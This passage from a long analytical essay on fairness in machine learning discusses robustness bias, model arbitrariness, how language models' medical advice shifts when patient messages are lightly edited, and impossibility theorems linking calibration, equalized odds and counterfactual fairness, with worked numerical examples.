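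Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem. To say what would have happened to a Black applicant who had been white, an analyst has to decide what else in the applicant's life would have been different, such as the street they grew up on or the quality of their school. Each choice can lead to a different verdict on the model, and the data don't determine which is right. Kasirzadeh and Smart warn that the method may depend on an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

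One reply is that an auditor who edits a name changes only the model's input, so the auditor doesn't need to imagine changing anyone's race or sex. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this position. They define fairness as consistency when a detail changes, and say they are not testing a causal property. The reply works, but it narrows the conclusion. A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, so a changed decision shows that the model reacted to the name without showing which of those associations caused it.

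Defenders of causal models can reply that a diagram at least makes its assumptions visible. This helps others challenge a false assumption, but doesn't make it true. Kusner and colleagues accept that choosing the equations requires strong assumptions, and they mention variants that let a model use some facts influenced by group membership if the analyst considers them legitimate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers should state openly how they think society works and what they count as discrimination, but they deny that a diagram with a separate box for sex is a sound way to do it.

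Another reply is that an analyst can detect unequal treatment without defining sex or race. If a model rejects a résumé under one name and accepts it under another, the rejected applicant has a complaint whichever theory of social groups is correct. This is persuasive when the name alone changes the decision, but less so for the employment gap, where someone first has to decide whether the two résumés deserve the same answer.

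Individual fairness compares only real people, not imaginary ones, but someone still has to decide which differences between them are relevant. For example, whoever sets the distance between applicants has to decide whether a woman who took two years off to raise a child is as well qualified as a man who worked throughout.

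## Whether one group's decisions are easier to overturn

A typing error or a blurred photograph can change more decisions in one group than in another, even though neither indicates which group a person belongs to. The difference depends on how often these flaws occur in each group, how far they move a person's score, and how close that score was to the threshold.

### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measured whether one group tends to be closer to the threshold than another. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its decision changes. A person's margin, d(x), is the distance from their input x to the nearest point on that boundary. With a loan score, the margin is simply the number of points between the score and the threshold. A model shows robustness bias if one group's members are significantly closer to the boundary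 than everyone else, or significantly farther from it. For a disturbance of size τ:

RB(group, τ) = | Pr(d(x) > τ | x in the group, decision correct) − Pr(d(x) > τ | x not in the group, decision correct) |

Each probability is the share of correct decisions that a disturbance of size τ can't change. Because the result depends on τ, Nanda and colleagues also combine all sizes. For every τ, they plot the share of a group's members who get a correct decision and have a margin above τ, and then compare the areas under the curves:

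σ(group) = (area for the group − area for the other groups) / area for the other groups

A negative σ means the group's correct decisions are easier to overturn. The area equals the group's accuracy times the average margin of its correct decisions, so a less accurate group has a lower σ even when its margins are the same. An evaluator therefore has to read σ alongside accuracy.

### Equal errors, unequal margins

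Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and half of each group is creditworthy.

| | Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved | 75 | 10 | 30 |
| Creditworthy, approved | 62 | 30 | 10 |
| Creditworthy, refused | 58 | 8 | 2 |
| Creditworthy, refused | 45 | 2 | 8 |
| Not creditworthy, approved | 75 | 2 | 8 |
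| Not creditworthy, approved | 62 | 8 | 2 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 58 | 30 | 10 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 45 | 10 | 30 |

The model is 80% accurate in both groups, with false negative and false positive rates of 20%. But only 25% of the correct decisions in group A have a margin above 3 points, compared with 75% in group B. The robustness bias at τ = 3 is therefore 50 percentage points, and σ is −55% for group A.

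A mistake that shifts every score by 3 points shows what this means for applicants:

| Change to every score | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 points lower | 80% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| 3 points higher | 4% | 16% | 80% | 40% |

A small margin makes a deserved approval easier to lose, but it also makes a refusal easier to reverse. When scores fall, group A loses 30 of its 40 deserved approvals and group B loses 10. When scores rise, 8 of the 10 people wrongly refused in group A get their loans, compared with 2 of the 10 in group B. Robustness bias doesn't measure this second effect because its formula leaves out wrong decisions.

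Nanda and colleagues give an example in which the imbalance is avoidable. A straight line separates two categories of points with 100% accuracy, but a small disturbance could change the decision for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. With another line that is just as accurate, the decision could change for 30% of each subgroup.

### The effort needed to reverse a refusal

Recourse is a refused person's ability to obtain a yes by changing something, such as paying off a debt. One way to compare groups is:

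recourse gap = average effort a refused person in group A needs − average effort a refused person in group B needs

If effort is measured in points, refused applicants in group A need 5.1 more points on average to be approved, compared with 11.9 in group B. For refused applicants who were creditworthy, the averages are 4.6 and 12.4. Group B's refusals are therefore harder to reverse, although group A's approvals are less secure. Which group is worse off depends on whether mistakes in the data or lasting refusals do more harm.

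Points don't measure effort well, though. Earning an extra $5,000 is harder for someone on a low wage, and nobody can lower their age. Two groups can have the same margins and still face unequal recourse if the changes that would affect the decision are harder for one of them to make. Nanda and colleagues describe robustness bias as closely related to Heidari and colleagues' effort-based definition of fairness, but robustness bias also covers changes that nobody chose, such as noise in a photograph.

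Easy recourse can also be fragile. An applicant who raises their score from 58 to the cutoff of 60 gets the loan with no margin, so a clerical error that lowered the score by one point would lead to a denial.

### Estimating a margin

For a linear model, which adds up weighted facts about a person, the margin has an exact formula:

d(x) = | w·x + b | / ‖w‖

Here w·x + b is the score minus the threshold, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. Deep neural networks have boundaries too irregular for an exact calculation, so Nanda and colleagues estimated margins in two ways.

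An adversarial attack searches for a small change that makes the model give a different answer. For an image, the program computes which change to the pixels would weaken the current answer fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the answer changes. The size of the total change is an upper bound on the margin, since a smaller change might also have worked. Because the attack searches for the most damaging direction, ordinary noise of the same size will usually change fewer decisions.

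Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on how much an image must change to overturn a decision. The program adds random noise to the image many times and takes the model's most common answer. In the usual version, the noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation s. If the most common answer has probability p, no change smaller than s × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%. The guarantee covers this smoothed model and not the original one, so the lower bound and an upper bound measured on the original model don't apply to the same margin.

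Nanda and colleagues compared attacks and smoothing with exact margins from a simple model, for 151 categories of images and groups of people. Each of the two attacks agreed with the exact calculation in 125 cases (83%) on whether a category was more or less robust than the rest. Smoothing agreed in 101 (67%), not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

### Faces and voices

The original experiments used image classifiers that are now old, such as AlexNet and ResNet50. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the models predicted a person's age group. By both kinds of estimate, images of Black people tended to be less robust than others in every model tested, although the size of the difference varied. Images of Asian people tended to be more robust under smoothing. In models first trained on general photographs, some of the differences were already present after one round of further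 training, so a developer can inherit robustness bias from a model built for another purpose.

Nanda and colleagues concede that predicting age from a face is a flawed task. No age prediction clearly helps or harms the person either, so the results show which group's predictions were easier to change but not which group would be harmed.

A later test has a clearer practical meaning. In *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, Dooley (2022) added simulated natural disturbances, such as noise, to photographs and tested whether commercial software could still detect the faces in them. The software was less robust for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or stood in dim light.

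Such results can come from unequal margins, but also from a disturbance that damages one group's data more than another's. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, give the example of telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission and degrade women's voices more than men's. A speech model could have equal margins for both sexes on clean recordings and still make more errors on women's voices over the phone. An auditor who measured only margins would miss this, so it is safer to apply the disturbance itself and record which decisions change and in which direction.

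### Models that disagree about the same person

A decision can also depend on which people happened to be in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by drawing many random samples from one dataset, training a model on each, and checking how often the models agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models say no and B₁ say yes:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

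This is the chance that two different models picked at random agree. It is 1 when all the models give the same answer and about 0.5 when they split evenly. It is like 1 minus the noise floor, but it compares retrained models instead of repeated runs. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a skewed label doesn't affect it directly, but models that always agree can all be wrong.

Cooper and colleagues trained sets of 101 models on the Broward County data that ProPublica made famous. With random forests, a common type of classifier, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were split almost evenly. The models disagreed about equally often for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, a set of American census records used to predict who earns more than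 $50,000, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

The researchers then let the system decline to predict when self-consistency was below 0.75, so that at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. In a second version, each of the 101 was itself the majority vote of many models, which made them agree more often and left fewer people without a prediction. The table compares the error rates of the remaining people with those of an average single model:

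| Data and type of error | Average single model | Unstable cases set aside | Majority votes first, then set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives: men / women | 11.6% / 5.3% | 7.6% / 3.5% | 10.7% / 4.9% |
| Gap (points) | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York home loans, false negatives: Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% | 8.0% / 5.8% |
| Gap (points) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Broward County, false positives: non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 12.9% / 11.1% |
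| Gap (points) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Setting unstable cases aside made the models more accurate for every group, but it didn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. The gap shrank on Adult, but men's false negative rate remained about 2.2 times women's in all three columns. It grew on the home loans because non-Hispanic applicants gained more in relative terms. The changes in the Broward County gap were small compared with the variation between repetitions.

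Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard datasets are close to fair once arbitrariness is taken into account. The table supports the narrower claim that, on two of the three datasets, the gap was already small for the average single model before anyone set cases aside. Individual models had very different gaps, so a study that tests only a few models can report a large gap by chance. A lender or court that uses one model still exposes people to that model's gap, whatever the average is.

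These results also do not contradict ProPublica's, because ProPublica's describe the COMPAS scores that officials used, while Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same defendants' records.

The error rates also leave out everyone without a prediction. With random forests, that would be almost half of the people in the Broward County data. On Adult, men went without a prediction more often than women. A model would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the Adult cases left without a prediction, compared with 17% of all cases, so declining to predict avoids many mistakes. Cooper and colleagues argue that it is better to pass more of one group's cases to some other process than to decide them arbitrarily. Whether this is fairer depends on how well that process treats those people.

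### Small edits to patients' messages

The strongest evidence on language models comes from medicine, where researchers have recorded whether small edits to patients' messages lead to more care or less. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, excluding conditions tied to one sex. The researchers made nine edits, including typing errors, extra spaces, a more uncertain or more colourful tone, and a change of the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered each message three times. A smaller model then extracted the answers to three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a test.

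The researchers measured how often the advice changed, and how often it changed towards less care. They subtracted the rates they found when they merely ran the original message again, so the figures are percentage points above the noise floor:

| Edit | Home care advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Visit advice changed | Changed to "no visit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
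| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

A colourful tone caused the largest increase in how often models wrongly told patients to manage at home, judged against clinicians' answers. It raised the rate by 5.9 percentage points, while typing errors raised it by 1.8.

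*The Medium is the Message* doesn't report how often advice changed towards more care, but subtraction gives an estimate if all the rates are shares of all cases. Typing errors changed home care advice in an extra 7 cases per 100, and only about one of those changes was towards less care, so most were towards more care. With a colourful tone, the changes split about evenly between more and less care. Advice on visits, however, moved towards less care. With extra spaces, changes to "no visit" rose by more than changes overall, so changes in the other direction must have become rarer than between two runs of the same message.

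Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the new errors. In a further test, models diagnosed 1,333 cases from either a written description or a simulated conversation. Their accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every edit, including about 7 points after typing errors.

After most edits, models changed their advice about whether a patient needed a visit more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women that they didn't need one. When the edit added extra spaces, female patients received about 7% more errors than male patients. Under several edits, models changed their home care advice more often for men, but they were still more likely to wrongly tell women to manage at home. The researchers found similar gaps when they removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender that the model guessed.

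### Comparing models with medical students and physicians

People also react to wording, but models may react more. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 medical students with four language models. Both groups answered the same three questions about 800 texts, which were versions of 200 cases. On average, the students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and nearly always recommended tests or referrals.

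The paper concludes that changes of gender and style affect models more than people, but its measure doesn't establish this. It uses mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the answer to the edited text from the answer to the original. This is low when a model or person gives nearly the same answer to every case, even if the edits never change an answer. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes its answer has a mutual information of about 0.10. A student who says yes to half of the cases, then changes 20% of the yes answers and 20% of the no answers, scores 0.19 and so appears more stable.

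The clearer result is that students recommended home care over 30% more often, and tests or referrals 20% less often, when they read AI-written summaries of simulated consultations instead of the original descriptions. The models' recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, in which case the change in wording was relevant to the decision.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger comparison with ten physicians, who gave 7,356 sets of answers. The researchers altered the cases by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone slightly more colourful or uncertain, for example by adding "really" or "maybe". Three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers counted the majority answer to the original text as correct.

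Some edits may have changed the medical meaning. The last column of the table therefore covers only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit:

| | Accuracy on original text | Change after edits, stable cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
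| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Models with similar accuracy, such as GPT-4o and Qwen, differed greatly in how much the edits affected them. The physicians' figure is less informative, since the researchers chose cases where the physicians' answers were stable. The physicians' votes also determined which answers were correct.

The study has no neutral rewrite as a baseline. DeepSeek's accuracy on visits fell from 83% on the original texts to between 59% and 62% after each of the four edits. Because the drop was almost the same for a new gender as for an added "maybe", the rewriting in general may have caused it, and a neutral rewrite would have helped test this. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

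### Too little care or too much

The studies don't show a general shift towards too little care. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that edits often strengthened this tendency. But under some edits, Qwen wrongly advised patients to manage at home much more often than other models, and DeepSeek often made both kinds of error. *The Medium is the Message* found more wrongly withheld care, but it focused on reductions in care and tested older models with different edits.

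The same kind of edit can push advice in either direction. In one message, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests. When the patient sounded less certain, all five models recommended a test or referral. In another message, a cancer patient reported a week of trouble swallowing. After a similar edit, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests, although the physicians still thought both necessary. That error could delay treatment for a serious problem.

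The evidence that women receive too little care is also mixed. In the 2026 study, most differences in accuracy between male and female patients were not statistically significant. The most consistent exception was MedGemma, whose advice on visits was 8.5 points less accurate for women. But after the researchers swapped the genders, its advice was still 5.5 points less accurate for the same patients, now described as men. If the word "female" had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it.

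The cases account for roughly 7 points of the original gap and the stated gender for 1.5. This assumes that the original gap is the sum of the two effects, and that the gap after the swap is the effect of the cases minus the effect of the stated gender. The women in the data probably had problems that this model judged less well. The same could be true of the gender gaps in *The Medium is the Message*, which also compared women and men with different complaints. If so, the errors could still harm the women who received them, but removing gender from the messages would do little to prevent those errors.

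## Conflicts between the criteria

A model usually cannot be equally accurate, equally balanced in its errors and equally robust for every group, although an evaluator might want all three. The correlations between accuracy, consistency and bias in the study of language models as judges might have been different with other models, but some conflicts follow from arithmetic alone. When two groups have different base rates, no model that makes mistakes can satisfy every criterion at once. Other conflicts depend on assumptions about the data, and it is less clear how many real models they affect.

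### Equally reliable ratings

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one equation to explain how Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about COMPAS. The equation includes the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which requires the same PPV in each group.

Take a group of n defendants with base rate p, false negative rate FNR and false positive rate FPR. Then:

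true positives = n × p × (1 − FNR)

false positives = n × (1 − p) × FPR

By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the false positives by the true positives and rearranging gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can differ only through p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, so unequal base rates lead to unequal false positive rates. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of defendants rated high-risk reoffend and the model misses 20% of reoffenders. Each group has 1,000 defendants. Half reoffend in group A and a fifth in group B.

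| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Don't reoffend, rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A court could equalise the false positive rates at 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the model would then have to miss 80% of the reoffenders in group A. The court couldn't equalise the rates at 20%, because with a PPV of 80% group B's rate can't exceed 6.25% even if the model catches every reoffender. A model can avoid this conflict only if all its positive predictions are correct, because its false positive rate is then zero at any base rate.

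Given the base rates in Broward County, equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was almost 2, so the difference in base rates explains much of the gap but not all of it.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap affects sentences. If a court gives everyone rated high risk the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest, the groups' average sentences differ by the difference in their rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With sentences of 6 and 18 months, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B.

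### Scores that state a probability

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in both groups, and so on for every score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
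- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts everyone's outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who turn out positive and x the average score of those who turn out negative. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate:

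p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to:

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Suppose people with the positive outcome have an average score of 0.8 in two groups, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 20%. Calibration then requires people without the outcome to average 0.20 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, but balance requires that average to be the same in both groups. Both criteria can be met only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which means perfect prediction.

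Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a useful score will meet them. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but it doesn't help a court distinguish between defendants. In Hedden's coin example, both rooms have a base rate of 50% and every label is calibrated, yet the coins that land heads have an average label of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B.

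The theorem holds however the scores are produced. The conflict remains even if the model has access to people's race, or if a judge estimates the risks instead.

### When measures of direction disagree

Measures of the direction of errors can also contradict each other. The table compares two models for the groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. Model 1 has equal PPVs for both groups, and Model 2 has error rates of 20% for both.

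| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False negatives / false positives (counts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.12 |
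| Accuracy | 80% | 92% | 80% | 80% |

Model 2 satisfies equalized odds and has no accuracy gap, but it fails treatment equality. In group B it makes 160 false positives and only 40 false negatives, because the group has 800 actual negatives and 200 actual positives. Group B's mean signed error is therefore +0.12.

Model 1 passes treatment equality and has a mean signed error of zero in both groups, but it fails equalized odds. Hellman's ratio, which divides one error rate by the other, differs between groups under Model 1 and is equal under Model 2. Treatment equality holds for Model 1 but not for Model 2, even though it also compares false positives with false negatives. When base rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and treatment equality only if it makes at most one kind of error.

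Berk and colleagues show the same conflict in their invented parole figures. They cut the men's false negatives from 400 to 200 to give men the same ratio of errors as women. This lowers the men's false negative rate to 20%, while the women's stays at 40%. They describe the change as tuning the model, but the men's false positives stay at 200, so the adjusted model is also more accurate. Moving a threshold alone would normally add false positives.

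### Equal accuracy and robustness

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) report in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that making a model equally accurate for every group can make its decisions easier to overturn. Equal accuracy, their fairness criterion, doesn't guarantee equal false positive and false negative rates. When base rates differ between groups, equalizing those rates doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either.

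The proof concerns a model that sorts people by a single number and a cut-off. The numbers in group A form a narrow bell curve, and those in group B form a wider one with a higher centre. The correct label is negative for everyone in A and positive for everyone in B. Because B's numbers are more spread out, more of them fall on the wrong side of the most accurate cut-off. Equalising the errors requires moving the cut-off towards the centre of group A, where A's members cluster, so more people end up close to it. A model built to resist disturbances moves its cut-off the other way, into a region with fewer people.

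Write K for the width of B's curve divided by the width of A's. The cut-off that equalises the errors is:

centre of A + (centre of B − centre of A) / (K + 1)

If the centres are −1 and +1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the cut-off is −1 + 2/3 = −0.33. The table compares this cut-off with two others, for groups of equal size. The last two columns show the share of each group with a correct decision that a shift of 0.3 could overturn.

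| Aim of the cut-off | Position | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Could be overturned, A | Could be overturned, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | −0.33 | 25% | 25% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Highest accuracy | 0.24 | 11% | 35% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Fewest errors after a shift of up to 0.3 | 0.48 | 7% | 40% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

Equalising accuracy raises the share of people with vulnerable correct decisions from about 6% to about 8%. In this example it also makes robustness less equal, since members of A become twice as vulnerable as members of B. Tran and colleagues prove that equalising accuracy makes decisions less accurate overall and less robust, as long as the curves don't differ too much in width and the disturbance is not too large. They also prove that, of all the cut-offs between the two centres, the one that equalises errors has the smallest average margin.

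The assumption that group and label coincide is severe. In lending, it would mean that nobody in group A could repay a loan and everybody in group B could. "Equal accuracy" then means that the model's false positive rate equals its false negative rate. It doesn't compare two groups that each include people who could repay and people who couldn't. The proof therefore doesn't show that equalising false negative rates between men and women, for example, would make a model less robust.

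Tran and colleagues ran experiments on more complicated models, trained on photographs of faces, clothing and everyday objects. They added a training penalty for differences between groups and gradually increased its weight. As the weight rose, the accuracy gaps shrank, but the models made more mistakes overall and their margins fell. Adversarial attacks caused up to 9% more errors than in models trained without the penalty.

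This evidence also has limits. The margin estimates use the difference between a model's two highest probabilities, which only approximates distance to the boundary, so the attacks are the better test. In the clothing and object experiments, each category again served as both label and group.

The fair models became more robust when Tran and colleagues capped the penalty for each mistake in training. Usual training methods penalise a mistake more heavily the farther it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few distant mistakes can pull the boundary towards them. The training method, rather than equal accuracy itself, may therefore have caused some of the loss of robustness in the experiments.

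### Corrections that make decisions more arbitrary

A correction for group fairness can also make individual decisions depend more on chance. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten models on the same data, varying only the random numbers that start training. They applied standard fairness corrections and measured how much the models' scores for each person differed. Cooper and colleagues instead varied the training data and did not apply such corrections.

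In a test where models predicted American students' performance, the original models mostly agreed. After correction, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% of students the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. The fairness and accuracy figures did not show this.

Results from Brazil's college entrance exam were similar. Long and colleagues measured unfairness by averaging the gaps between racial groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The corrections cut it from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, scores varied less than before for the more stable half of the students and much more for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of the students, so corrections don't always have this effect. Enforcing fairness more or less strictly made little difference.

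Adding a fairness requirement can leave more room for disagreement between models. In an example from Long and colleagues, the most accurate threshold is 0, but it has an unfairness of 0.15. A limit of 0.1 rules out that threshold, and the best remaining choices are one on each side of it. These two are equally accurate and equally fair, but they treat the people who fall between them differently.

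Equal accuracy across groups doesn't limit how much models disagree about individuals either. If ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of every group, each model is 90% accurate in every group, but every person gets a wrong answer from one model and a right answer from the other nine.

The spread of scores probably exaggerates how much the corrections change the decisions people receive. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 hardly differ, but they lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The corrections tend to push scores towards 0 or 1, so the same disagreement produces a much larger spread after correction. The share of people who get different decisions from different models is a better measure for this purpose.

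Averaging the scores of several corrected models reduced the variation. Returning it to its original level took 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data. The averaged models stayed fair in these tests, but Long and colleagues could not prove that averaging always preserves fairness.

### Counterfactual fairness and approval rates

Counterfactual fairness requires that each person would have received the same decision in another group. This can imply demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter prove this for cases in which people's background factors are unrelated to their group. Counterfactually fair predictions then depend only on factors that have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions have the same distribution too. In the car insurance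 example, an insurer that charges for aggressiveness will charge both racial groups the same on average, because the groups are equally aggressive.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva accepts this for the simplest causal models but not in general. If the background factors are related to group membership without being caused by it, a prediction can be counterfactually fair and still differ on average between groups. In an appendix to their original paper, Kusner and colleagues had already set out conditions under which parity follows.

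When counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, it conflicts with calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a calibrated score's average within a group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. A counterfactually fair score would give these groups the same average, so it couldn't be calibrated within each group.

Counterfactual fairness can also share a weakness of demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for graduate admissions at Berkeley, if no other factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other facts in the model. Women had a lower overall admission rate there, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Demographic parity counts that difference as unfair even if every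 department treats men and women alike.

The reverse claim is more disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a developer can turn any prediction that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by treating the prediction itself as the person's background factor. Because the prediction has the same distribution in every group, it counts as unrelated to group, and a model that simply outputs it produces the same result whichever group the person belongs to.

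Silva objects that this confuses a number the developer calculated with a real cause of the person's situation. Suppose a college ranks applicants within their own group and admits the top half of each. This satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair only if each applicant would have held the same rank in the other group. Someone two standard deviations above average in one group might have been two above average in the other, or only one, which is the expected figure if the correlation between people's actual and counterfactual scores is 0.5. The college can't learn this correlation from data, because it never observes the same person in both groups.

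Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the developer can choose the causal model, and they acknowledge that their claim fails when someone else has already specified it. Their result is useful as a warning that a developer with this choice can call any prediction with equal approval rates counterfactually fair, but it doesn't show that equal approval rates and counterfactual fairness are the same criterion.

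Their experiments give a more practical reason to prefer simple methods. On several datasets, two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better than three methods designed for counterfactual fairness, in fairness, accuracy and computing time. The simple methods also kept the members of each group in their original order.

### Policies that serve everyone's goals worse

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compares causal fairness criteria with what decision-makers want to achieve. The paper simulates a college with 100,000 applicants and limited places. The college knows each applicant's race and test score. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities and has lower scores on average. All the admissions officers want more graduates, but they differ in how much they value admitting more students from that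 group.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy that every admissions officer would prefer and that needs no more places. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that almost every policy satisfying counterfactual fairness or a causal version of equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. In the simulation, the college could have had more graduates and a more diverse student body by dropping the fairness constraint.

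The proof for the causal version of equalized odds starts from the officers' preferences, under which every efficient policy has one cut-off score for each group. Equalized odds requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, so choosing a cut-off for one group determines the cut-off for the other. The number of places then fixes both. But the criterion also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, and with both cut-offs already fixed, these rates could match only by coincidence. The same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds.

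In the simulation, counterfactual fairness has the even more extreme consequence that the college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their race or test score. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for the people they might have been in the other group. If they might have had any test score in that group, everyone there must also have the highest chance, because an average can't equal the maximum unless every value does. The same argument, applied to someone in that group, shows that everyone in the first applicant's group must have this chance too.

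If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The result depends on how much uncertainty there is about what would have happened. If belonging to another group would have changed everyone's score by exactly ten points, the college could use two cut-offs ten points apart. The insurance example has this simple structure, so the insurer could be counterfactually fair without charging everyone the same. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such exact relationships unusual, which seems right for test scores.

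"Dominated" here also means only that a policy is worse for officers who care about graduation and diversity and give no weight to fairness in itself. An applicant who would be admitted under the constrained policy but not under the alternative has a reason to prefer the constraint. The proof shows that these criteria lead to a loss in graduates and diversity, but not how large the loss is in a real college or whether it is justified.

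### How nearly the criteria can hold together

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few regulators or lenders need. According to Elzayn and Goldin's *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Bell and colleagues found in 2023 that models can often satisfy several criteria at once if small violations are acceptable, and that this becomes easier as models improve.

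Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation that helps explain why. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if not within each group:

score gap + calibration gap = mean squared error × (share of positives who belong to group A − share of negatives who belong to group A)

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between scores and outcomes. The score gap compares people in different groups who have the same outcome, and the calibration gap compares those who have the same score. Both gaps are averages that give more weight to outcomes or scores at which both groups have many members.

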